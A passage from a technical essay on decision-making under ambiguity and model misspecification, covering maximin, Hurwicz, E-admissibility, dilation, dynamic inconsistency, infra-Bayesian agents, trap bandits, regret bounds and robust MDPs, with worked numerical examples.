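Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, use this formula in a robot planner, where α = 0 gives maximin and α = 1 gives full optimism. On the roof, climbing is worth −4 + 3.8α, so the person climbs if α is above about 0.79. With one uncertain action, a Bayesian who gives probability α to the lowest risk would choose the same way. With several, the two can differ, because an optimistic Hurwicz agent values a bet on blue as if the urn held 60 blue marbles and a bet on yellow as if it held 60 yellow ones.

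Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Climbing is best if the risk is below 10%, and calling is best if it is above, so the rule permits both. Suppose the person could also make a rope from knotted sheets, which takes 0.6 points' worth of effort and halves the risk. Using the rope beats calling only if the pipe's risk is below 8%, and it beats climbing without the rope only if that risk is above 12%. Both can't be true, so the rope is never the best of the three and the rule excludes it, even though neither of the others is better at every risk.

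Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's 2005 smooth model brings back probabilities over the possible distributions. As Bogdan explains, it applies a function φ (phi) to the expected value under each distribution, then averages the results using those probabilities. If φ is a straight line, only the average probability matters, as for a Bayesian. If φ is concave (bends downwards), bad possibilities count for more.

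For example, let φ(v) = −e^(−kv), where a larger k means more aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the person assigns a 90% probability to the risk being 2% and a 10% probability to it being 40%. The average risk is 5.8%, so a Bayesian climbs. With k = 1, climbing is equivalent to a sure payoff of −1.88, so the person calls. With k = 0.25, it is equivalent to −0.79, so the person climbs. On a slippery pipe with a known risk, there is only one distribution to consider, so φ does not affect the choice.

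| Rule | Value of climbing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, every risk from 2% to 40% equally likely | −2.1 | Call |
| Bayesian, 90% on the low risk | −0.58 | Climb |
| Maximin | −4 | Call |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | −2.1 | Call |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.9 | −0.58 | Climb |
| E-admissibility | −4 to −0.2 | Either |
| Smooth, 90% on the low risk, k = 1 | −1.88 | Call |
| Smooth, 90% on the low risk, k = 0.25 | −0.79 | Climb |

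Maximin, Hurwicz and the smooth model rank every pair of options, so their preferences are complete, but they can violate the sure-thing principle. E-admissibility gives up completeness and can leave two options unranked. This is different from ranking them as equally good, because a small improvement to one of two equally good options makes it the better choice, but may not be enough to decide between unranked options. For example, if calling became 0.01 points less embarrassing, the person on the roof would have just as much reason to hesitate.

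E-admissibility can permit more than one action, so a designer who adopts it needs a second rule for choosing among them. That rule is often maximin.

### What caution gains and loses

Maximin protects an agent against a badly mistaken prior, but it can reduce the agent's reward when the danger is absent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects on a toy problem. An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine also has a small chance of taking away 1,000 points. The cautious agent used ordinary probabilities for which machine was better, but it didn't assign a probability to whether the world was risky. Instead, it judged each choice by the worse of the two cases.

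The figures below are median losses, compared with an agent that knows everything about its world:

| Worlds that are risky | Bayesian's prior for risky | Bayesian's loss | Cautious agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did exactly as well as the cautious agent in the dangerous worlds and much better in the safe ones. The advantage claimed in the title therefore depends on a prior that is almost as wrong as possible. Still, 40 points is little to give up to avoid losing 600, and a designer who can't be sure the prior is accurate may want to make that trade.

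In larger environments, caution can also stop an agent from finding better rewards. Beard and colleagues placed a robot in a tunnel near a small reward, with a larger one farther away than it could plan. The cautious planner avoided the unknown part of the map and stayed near the small reward, while the optimistic one explored and earned more. The team found that cautious settings worked well when each sample gave the robot a lot of information about its environment, and optimism did better when samples were less informative.

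### Dilation

Some evidence makes a credal set wider. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose bias is completely unknown, then reports only that they landed alike. Let q be the probability that the second coin lands heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that both land heads is ½q, and the probability that they land alike is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. So:

P(fair coin landed heads | alike) = ½q / ½ = q

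Before the report, the probability of heads on the fair coin was exactly ½. Now it can be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent had been told instead that the coins landed differently, the probability would have been 1 − q, which also covers the whole range. The agent can therefore predict, before hearing either report, that its probability will go from ½ to the full range.

Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before the report, the ticket's expected net gain is 0.1 under every distribution, so a maximin agent buys it. After either report, the lowest expected net gain is −0.4, so the agent refuses. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the report. The information therefore has negative value for this agent, which is never the case for a Bayesian.

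The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows that credal sets are a faulty model of belief. If the agent knows that its probability for heads will soon cover the whole range from 0 to 1, it should apparently cover that range already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies.

The report is irrelevant only if q is exactly ½, and the agent doesn't know whether it is. If the agent knew that the second coin nearly always landed heads, "alike" would be strong evidence that the fair coin had landed heads too.

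Each distribution in the set also updates properly. The one with q = 0.9 moves its probability of heads to 0.9 after "alike" and to 0.1 after "different", which average to ½. The two reports therefore lead to different credal sets, even though both give the same interval for heads. This reply is convincing about belief but less so about action, because the maximin agent still refuses the ticket after either report.

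Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider two ways to avoid dilation. The agent could update its set differently, or it could be allowed only sets that cannot dilate. That restriction would exclude complete ignorance about the second coin, which is the kind of state that credal sets were meant to express.

### Abandoning a plan

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main objection is that ambiguity-averse agents have preferences that are inconsistent over time. Their example uses Ellsberg's urn and a prize of 10. Someone draws a marble and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins. If not, the agent bets on red or blue.

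Before learning whether the marble is yellow, a maximin agent plans to bet on blue. This plan wins on blue or yellow and has a lower expectation of 6.67, compared with 3.33 for a plan to bet on red. If the agent then learns that the marble isn't yellow, the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of blue is between 0 and 2/3. Betting on red now has a lower expectation of 3.33 and betting on blue has 0, so the agent switches to red.

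This happens because yellow had been a hedge against there being few blue marbles. Fewer blue marbles would have meant more yellow ones, so the chance of drawing one or the other was known. Once the agent knows that the marble isn't yellow, the bet depends on blue alone, and the chance of blue is unknown.

An agent that doesn't foresee the switch can lose money for certain. Suppose it can have the plain "red or yellow" bet for free, or pay 0.01 to enter the two-stage game. It pays because it expects to end up with "blue or yellow". It then switches to "red or yellow", so it has paid 0.01 for a bet it could have had for free.

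An agent that foresees the switch will try to avoid learning whether the marble is yellow. If it can choose its bet without knowing, it will stick to its plan, so it would pay up to 3.33 to stay ignorant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask whether a statistician could defend refusing to look at free data.

The agent could also force itself to follow its plan by discarding the distributions that would change its mind, but then a past expense can determine a later bet. Suppose that the agent wins nothing on yellow unless it has paid 3 points beforehand to make yellow win 10. It pays, and on learning that the marble isn't yellow, it bets on blue as planned. If the price had been 4, it would not have paid, and on hearing the same news it would have bet on red. Yet the marbles are the same in both cases, and the 3 points can't be recovered whichever color it bets on.

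Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, a reply published in 2009, accepts the arithmetic but disputes that it is irrational. A theorist would like to have three things:

- freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity
- choices that depend only on what can still happen
- plans that the agent will still want to carry out later

The last two together are equivalent to the sure-thing principle and the usual way of updating. Ellsberg's choices violate the principle, so anyone who accepts those choices has to give up at least one of the two. Siniscalchi would give up the requirement that plans match later wishes, and agrees that an agent is irrational if it fails to foresee that its wishes will change.

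On his account, the agent avoids the news to commit itself, like a smoker who throws away the cigarettes, and not because it dislikes information. If it could bind itself to bet on blue, hearing the news would do it no harm, and in problems where the news is useful it would want to hear it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the comparison and rejected it. They argued that, unlike a craving for nicotine, which is physical, a credal set is only a way of thinking that the agent is free to change.

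Siniscalchi's reply is of practical use for an artificial planner, because committing to a plan can be easy. A planner that works out a complete policy at the start and follows it will bet on blue and lose nothing by listening. But a planner that recalculates after every observation, as many POMDP planners do, will make the switch. Other remedies change the sets or the updating. Rectangular sets prevent such reversals by their structure, and the infra-Bayesian update accounts for what the agent would have received in the cases that an observation has excluded.

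A related puzzle involves two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5. Each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so a maximin agent that considers them one at a time refuses both. The philosopher Adam Elga used this in 2010 to argue that rational agents must have single probabilities, because no rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both bets. He later acknowledged that some rules do. A maximin agent that knows both offers are coming will plan to accept both, and it will still accept the second after taking the first, because the first bet alone could lose 10.

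*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, another reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, argues that many of their key arguments don't apply to quite a few of the newer models of ambiguity.

### Who chooses the set?

Levi's complaint about precise probabilities can also apply to credal sets, which are supposed to spare the agent from inventing a probability. He objects, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, that a precise number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on thin evidence. A maximin agent on the roof climbs if the top of its range is below 10% and calls if it is above, so its choice depends entirely on that one number. With the range of 2% to 40%, it calls, but it would climb if the person had remembered the figures as 2% to 9%. A Bayesian might well have been no more sensitive to a change in the prior.

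In the urn example, the evidence determines the set of distributions. Anyone who counts 30 red marbles out of 90 will arrive at the same set, while a Bayesian has to add an opinion about how the rest divide between blue and yellow. The engineers' limits on the weight of their self-driving car are similar, but the drainpipe example lacks such evidence unless somebody has surveyed drainpipes.

An agent that tries to avoid the problem by admitting every probability from 0 to 1 would never learn. Suppose it does this for the probability that the pipe is loose. One distribution in the set assigns probability 1 to a loose pipe, and since even a loose pipe sometimes holds, no number of safe descents can rule that distribution out. After a hundred safe descents, the range is still 0 to 1. Walley regarded this as a fair result for complete ignorance, and noted that slightly narrower sets can learn.

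How much narrower makes a difference. The table gives the number of safe descents that each agent needs to see before it will climb, with the same sound-or-loose pipe and payoffs as before:

| Starting probability that the pipe is loose | Safe descents needed |
|---|---|
| 50% (Bayesian) | 2 |
| 1% to 99% (maximin) | 5 |
| 0.1% to 99.9% (maximin) | 6 |
| 0% to 100% (maximin) | Never climbs |

An agent is sometimes right not to learn from experience. In another of Aryal and colleagues' problems, an unknown and possibly hostile process resets the odds of two slot machines every round. One machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other between 0.4 and 0.8. The maximin agent always plays the second, however often the first has paid out, because past results are no guide to the next round. But if the odds are in fact stable and the first machine is better, the agent will never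 switch to it.

Bayesians have no general account of where the numbers come from either. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. A designer with good records can often ignore the dispute, because a single prior and a set of priors that both allow for learning will usually recommend the same action after enough observations. But the starting assumptions determine what the planner does when it has only two or three observations, or when the first mistake is fatal.

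## When the real world is not among the planner's hypotheses

Bayesians and their critics disagree about how an agent should weigh the possibilities on its list, but both usually assume that the truth is on the list. In the drainpipe examples, the pipe was either sound or loose, and the planner had considered both. Learning theorists call this assumption realizability. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), a paper in economic theory, gives a strict version in which a single hypothesis must assign exactly the right probability to every outcome of every action the agent could take. If no hypothesis does, the model is misspecified. For example, a planner's model is misspecified if it has the right risk for climbing but the wrong odds that a call will bring help.

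### An agent smaller than its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares someone playing a video game with a robot that is part of the world it acts on. The player is outside the game and could in principle hold all of it in their head. The robot is smaller than its world, so it can't store an exact model of even one possible world, let alone the many that Bayesian reasoning starts from. An exact model would also have to describe the robot, including the model in its memory, so it would need to be as big as the robot.

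Prediction is even harder when the world reacts to the predictor. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road while the construction crew reads the map and builds the road somewhere else to prove it wrong. However much the mapmaker knows, every map is wrong once the crew has seen it.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is the best-known attempt to include every possible world among an agent's hypotheses. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. But no computer program can generate AIXI's own behavior. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, a world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, and guarantees that rely on realizability don't apply there. Building a larger agent doesn't help much either. *The World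 Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which being part of the environment constrains an agent whatever its capacity.

### Confident in the wrong coin

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time, and gives them even odds. The coin is in fact fair. A typical run of 200 tosses has 100 heads, and the odds in favor of 60% are then:

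(0.6¹⁰⁰ × 0.4¹⁰⁰) / (0.3¹⁰⁰ × 0.7¹⁰⁰) ≈ 630,000 to 1

The agent is now almost certain of something false, even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly. The rule only compares hypotheses with each other, and 60% fits the tosses much better than 30% does. A check from outside the rule would reveal the problem, because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives 100 heads or fewer in only about 0.3% of such runs. An agent that only updates has no reason to make that check.

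The general result uses relative entropy, also known as Kullback-Leibler divergence. With P for the true distribution and Q for a hypothesis, it is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

This is the average number of bits by which one observation favors the truth over the hypothesis. For the fair coin, it is 0.126 bits for the 30% hypothesis and 0.029 bits for the 60% hypothesis. Each toss therefore favors the 60% hypothesis over the 30% hypothesis by 0.096 bits on average, so the odds in its favor double about every ten tosses.

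Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that when a model is misspecified, belief ends up, under certain conditions, within a limited set of hypotheses. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* gives the form economists now use: if the agent's actions don't affect its data, belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that this also holds for much more flexible models.

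Berk also showed that belief need not settle within this set. Suppose the coin is fair and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time, so both are equally far from the truth. The odds for 60% are 1.5 to the power of heads minus tails. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for either side is not unusual, and it gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 for the hypothesis it favors. As the tosses continue, the lead will keep switching between heads and tails, and the agent will repeatedly go from being nearly certain of one false hypothesis to being nearly certain of the other.

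Without realizability, the agent still has a guarantee about prediction. Demski and Garrabrant explain that its total loss, in bits, exceeds that of any hypothesis on its list by at most log₂(1/prior). The agent that gave even odds to the 60% hypothesis will lose at most 1 bit more than someone who believed it from the start, over any number of tosses. The guarantee also applies to AIXI, which predicts almost as well as any computable predictor. But the proofs that AIXI acts well assume realizability, and Demski and Garrabrant say we don't know how well it would act without that assumption.

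### When a wrong model still gives the right action

The roof is again low enough that a fall loses 10 points but isn't fatal. The person comes down once a day and has watched thousands of neighbors use the pipe. The person considers only two hypotheses, a 5% risk of falling and a 40% risk. As before, climbing is better than calling if the risk is below 10%.

| True risk | Hypothesis the person settles on | What they do | Loss per day compared with the best choice |
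|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Climb | 0 |
| 15% | 5% | Climb | 0.5 |
| 25% | 40% | Call | 0 |

All three beliefs are false, but only one leads to the wrong choice. The person chooses wrongly only if the true risk is between 10%, above which calling is better, and about 18%, above which the 40% hypothesis is the closer of the two. *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (2026) makes the similar point that some errors in an approximate belief lead the agent to a much worse action, while others of the same size hardly matter.

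The hypothesis "closest" in relative entropy can also be one that nobody wants. According to *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025), relative entropy is particularly sensitive to outliers and contaminated data. Suppose a pipe fails once in a million descents, and the person considers only two hypotheses, the true risk and a risk of 12%. A clerk mistakenly records 2% of the safe descents as falls. The recorded rate of 2% is much nearer to zero than to 12%, yet its relative entropy is 0.26 bits for the true hypothesis and 0.10 for the other. The true hypothesis has the higher relative entropy because it makes each false report so improbable. With enough records, the person becomes certain that the risk is 12% and calls for help every day.

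*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, therefore justifies Bayes' rule more narrowly. The updated belief is the best compromise between staying close to the prior and fitting the data, if the logarithm of the probability is the right measure of fit. Someone who cares more about staying off the ground than about predicting a clerk's records may want a different measure.

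The pipe-watcher's data came from the neighbors, but when an agent's data depend on its own actions, the closest hypothesis can differ from one action to the next. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai (2025) studied this for Thompson sampling, a method that draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts as if it were true, and updates the probabilities. In one simulation, the agent assumed that the payoff followed a smooth curve with a single peak, as revenue might when a seller raises a price. The true curve had a dip exactly where the peak should have been. The agent quickly discarded the hypotheses that fitted badly whichever action it took, but its final best estimate differed from run to run.

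The planner's regret per round, or how much less reward it earned than an agent that knew the truth, stopped falling toward zero. But Dai found that its average regret was not much worse than that of a planner with a correct model. This is encouraging, though the simulations cover only two kinds of payoff curve.

Sometimes an agent with a wrong model does better by departing from Bayes' rule. In the first coin example, a mixture that gives weight one third to "30%" and two thirds to "60%" predicts heads half the time. A Bayesian passes through this mixture on the way to certainty. An agent that moves only a small part of the way toward the Bayesian answer after each toss will stay close to the mixture. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) proves a result of this kind and describes a case in which such an agent finds the correct causal model while the Bayesian fails. However,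 another way of underreacting has the same long-run behavior as Bayes' rule.

Another approach is to keep the planner's updating the same and change how it chooses. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) uses a number for how much the decision maker fears that the whole model is wrong, separate from their attitude to ambiguity within the model.

### Possibilities that nobody listed

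A person who doubts whether the pipe is sound can estimate the probability of a fault, look for evidence and decide whether a test is worth the effort. They can't do any of this for wasps nesting behind the pipe if that possibility has never occurred to them. Philosophers and economists call this unawareness. It differs from assigning a probability of zero, because the person has no opinion about wasps at all. When they calculate the value of information, they leave out every observation that matters only because of wasps.

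One remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", to the list. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, so the designer must specify what "something else" predicts. For the coin, the designer might define it as every bias being equally likely and give it a prior of 1%. In a typical run with equal numbers of heads and tails, its probability rises to about 10% after 200 tosses, 82% after 400 and more than 99% after 600. The agent then predicts from the observed frequency and is nearly right.

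But this catch-all covers only biases in the coin. If the coin alternated between heads and tails forever, the agent would keep predicting heads about half the time and never detect the pattern. A planner must also know what each action would achieve if "something else" were true. Calling for help makes sense if a pipe is loose, but it may not if the problem is one that nobody has described.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for how an agent should revise its probabilities when it becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent scales down the probabilities of the old possibilities by the same factor, so that their relative odds stay the same, and gives the remainder to the new one. If the person on the roof thinks of the wasps and gives them 20%, "sound" and "loose", which now mean sound or loose without wasps, each drop from 50% to 40%. The rule is called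 reverse Bayesianism because the list of possibilities grows, whereas Bayes' rule shortens it.

The rule doesn't determine the 20%. It is also less convincing when the new idea is relevant to the old ones. Someone who remembers that builders have been working on the house may suspect both a half-removed pipe and new brackets, which would make "sound" more likely relative to "loose".

Calibrated estimates can hide this kind of ignorance. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. In *Position*, a paper about AI assistants that act on their own initiative, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue that such systems treat ignorance as uncertainty about variables they already represent. If the system has framed its task wrongly, its estimates are calibrated within the wrong frame. They add that early, decisive action can change the situation so much that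 the evidence of the mistake disappears.

The pipe that is dangerous only when wet shows how this can happen. If four days in ten are wet, a planner with no variable for rain predicts a 40% risk every day. Over a year of descents, that prediction is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong every day. The planner always calls, scoring −1 each time. With rain in the model, it would climb on dry days and call on wet ones, averaging −0.4. A calibration test that pools all days would not reveal this loss.

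Kaur and colleagues also reviewed existing kinds of AI assistant and concluded that none fully addresses unknown unknowns. Systems that ask users clarifying questions came closest. This argument is about design and isn't evidence of how often real systems fail for this reason.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, tries to work with deliberately incomplete hypotheses. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example of a stream of bits in which every other bit is 0. An agent may be unable to model the whole stream but still learn this one fact. The hypothesis is then a credal set, which contains every probability distribution with that property and leaves the remaining bits unspecified. It counts as true if the real distribution is in the set.

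*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies the idea to predicting the motion of a car. The laws of physics limit how far a car can move in the next second, but they don't determine what the driver will do. A hypothesis therefore lists the possible motions from each position without giving them probabilities. The learner also predicts a set of motions. It makes a mistake if the car's actual motion is outside the set, or if the set includes a motion that the true hypothesis rules out.

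An infra-Bayesian agent judges a policy by its lower expectation, so it chooses by maximin. The last section described how a maximin agent can make a plan, update each distribution separately and then abandon the plan. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by storing two more numbers with each distribution:

1. Each member of the set has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. It values a payoff function f at λ × E_μ[f] + b. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0.
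2. The value of a policy is the lowest value that any member of the set gives it.
3. After an observation, the agent keeps the part of each distribution that agrees with it, without scaling the probabilities back up to 1. A member that made the observation improbable therefore carries less weight.
4. The agent adds to b whatever its policy would have earned in the branches that the observation ruled out, weighted by their probability.
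5. Finally, it shifts and rescales the values of all members together, so that a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change which policy is best.

Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the offset with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The game follows one of two sets of rules, and the agent has no probability for either. Under COPY, the agent gets 1 point for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says; if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

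When the coin lands tails, saying "tails" helps under COPY and does no harm under REVERSE HEADS, so the agent plans to do that. Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent simply updates, each answer earns 1 point under one set of rules and 0 under the other, so the two look equally good. The offsets break the tie. In the branch that didn't happen, the plan would have contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. Before the final rescaling, the values are:

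| Answer when the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it would have planned to do before the toss. Following the same steps, the agent with Ellsberg's urn keeps its bet on blue. Once it knows that the marble isn't yellow, blue is still worth 6.67 under every distribution, because the offset is large exactly when there are few blue marbles. Red may be worth as little as 3.33.

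The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choice now depends on what it would have won in a case it knows didn't happen. Siniscalchi gave up consistent plans to avoid this dependence, while infra-Bayesianism accepts it to keep plans consistent. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in 1993, so infra-Bayesianism's contribution is mainly to use the rule for agents that learn by acting.

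### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It can average hypotheses with weights, as a Bayesian does, or put them in one set without weights and judge each option by its worst case in that set. In their tests, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one when its set contained only one distribution, as the theory predicts.

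The main experiment is the earlier one with two slot machines, paying out 70% and 30% of the time, where the better one may be a trap. The cautious agent in it was infra-Bayesian. The fuller results include how often the trap took 1,000 points and how large the regret was in the worst runs:

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
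| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each play of the trapped machine has a 1% chance of springing the trap. Playing that machine once then loses 9.6 points on average compared with playing the other. The infra-Bayesian agent typically played it once, before it could tell the machines apart. The Bayesian with the wrong prior seems to have kept playing the trapped machine until it lost 1,000 points, which would happen within 100 rounds 63% of the time. The remaining runs, in which it never learned of the trap, have the highest regret because regret here counts expected rather than actual losses.

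The paper presents infra-Bayesianism as a way to handle worlds that the agent can't represent, but its experiment doesn't contain any. Every world that occurs is among both agents' hypotheses, and the losing Bayesian just gives the risky ones too little probability. Once an agent knows which machine pays better, playing it is worth 0.7 − 10q, where q is the probability that the world is risky, and playing the other is worth 0.3. The Bayesian therefore avoids the trap whenever q is above 4%. A prior of 5% would have made it cautious enough, even though that prior would still be badly wrong when 99% of the worlds are risky.

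Much the same applies to the experiment in which an unknown process resets the machines' odds every round within fixed limits. The Bayesian agents were certain of one extreme combination of odds. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would have chosen the same machine as the infra-Bayesian agent. They argue that the Bayesian has to add an assumption that the evidence doesn't supply. That is fair, but a uniform prior is the most obvious assumption, and it works here.

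A third experiment comes closer to the problem of a world that reacts to the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an open box always holds $1, and a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the open box alone. The infra-Bayesian agent evaluates whole policies, including their effect on the prediction, and it correctly takes only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. But the agent received a complete description of the game, including the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

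All these problems are tiny, with a handful of outcomes and no states, so the agent never has to plan a sequence of different actions. Aryal and colleagues leave larger problems to future work and acknowledge that the agent's regret remains linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the safe worlds, the agent loses 0.4 points in nearly every round because it avoids the better machine.

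### What the regret bounds promise

The theory offers better rates, but it measures regret against a lower standard. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define it for T rounds as:

Regret = T × (maximin value of a true hypothesis) − expected total reward

The maximin value is the most that an agent could guarantee itself per round if it knew only that this hypothesis was true. In a safe world with the two slot machines, the hypothesis "safe or risky" has a maximin value of 0.3. An agent that always plays the worse machine earns 0.3 per round, so it has no regret by this standard, although Aryal and colleagues would count a loss of 0.4 per round.

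Appel and Kosoy's learning algorithm works like a betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that wagers against the agent's current forecast whenever the two disagree. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecast kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, that bettor would eventually own more than this total. Since that is impossible, the conflict must be limited. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the agent expects more reward than it gets.

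This method improves the known regret bound for a robust version of the MDP, in which an opponent may choose the transition probabilities from a set each time. The new bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes T, while the earlier one grew with T to the power of two thirds. With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret per episode falls to about a tenth of its value, and the old one to about a fifth. The paper also determines which problems an agent can learn, meaning that regret grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below one. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether a fast one can reach the same rate remains open.

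Kosoy's paper on sets of predictions finds only three possible growth rates for the best learner's mistakes over N predictions. Depending on the list of hypotheses, the mistakes stay below a fixed number, grow roughly with √N, or grow in proportion to N. In the last case, the learner may never really learn.

Adding narrower hypotheses can raise an agent's guarantee. If "the world is safe" is on its list and true, Appel and Kosoy's guarantee rises to the maximin value of that hypothesis, which is 0.7 for the slot machines. But to find out whether it is true, the agent has to either play the machine that may be a trap or ask a mentor who already knows.

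These results weaken the realizability assumption but don't remove it, because at least one of the partial hypotheses still has to be true. "Cars obey the laws of physics" is a safe choice. "Pedestrians may do anything at a crosswalk but never cross elsewhere" also describes a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, but in Tempe its worst case would not have included the woman with the bicycle, who was crossing away from a crosswalk.

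## Planning for the worst case

The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap experiment applied its worst-case rule to single choices. A planner that must take many steps can apply a similar rule with a robust Markov decision process (robust MDP), which replaces the MDP's single table of transition probabilities with a set of tables called the uncertainty set. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward under the worst table in the set. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace the idea to the 1970s and its modern form to two independent 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

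### The robust Bellman equation

In its simplest form, the Bellman equation for a robust MDP is:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

U(s,a) is the set of admissible distributions over the next state after action a in state s. The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum, which theorists describe as the move of an imaginary opponent, "nature", who picks the probabilities after the planner picks the action.

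Nature's probabilities must still add up to 1. Badings and colleagues give an example in which one next state has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and the only other one has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If the planner wants to reach the first state, the worst case is 0.6, not 0.5, because the other state's probability can be at most 0.4.

Sam's choice between partying and relaxing shows how taking the minimum can change the best policy. With a 0.7 chance of staying healthy after a party, Sam's best policy was to party when healthy and relax when sick. If Sam knows only that this chance is between 0.5 and 0.9, the robust equation uses 0.5, even though the middle of the range is still 0.7. Partying when healthy then guarantees only 30.0, while always relaxing guarantees 32.8, so the robust policy is to always relax.

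Value iteration still works. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in an ordinary MDP. With γ = 0.8, ten rounds reduce that error to at most about 11% of its starting size.

### Where the set comes from

If the planner has records of past transitions, the designer can start with the observed frequencies and admit every table close enough to them. The allowed distance should be smaller where there are more observations. Suppose the person on the roof has records of 100 descents with 6 falls. A standard 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 2% to 13%. The top of that range is above the break-even risk of 10%, so the robust planner calls. If the records show 24 falls in 400 descents, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 4% to 9%, so the planner climbs.

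This construction guarantees that if the method produces a set containing the true table 95% of the time, then at least 95% of the time the policy's true expected reward is no lower than the worst case the planner calculated.

How the designer measures "close" also matters. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, compare three measures for a step near a cliff. The estimated probabilities give the catastrophe no chance at all, and the step has an expected value of 57.5. Each set has a radius of 0.25:

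| Measure of distance | Worst expected value | Probability nature can move to the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | −3.4 | 0 |
| Total variation (largest change in any event's probability) | −217.5 | 0.25 |
| Wasserstein (probability moved, times how far) | −345 | 0.40 |

Relative entropy is infinite if nature gives any probability to an outcome that the estimate rules out. A planner that uses it cannot prepare for an accident missing from its records, however large the radius. (The same radius means something different for each measure, so the table doesn't show that one is more cautious in general.)

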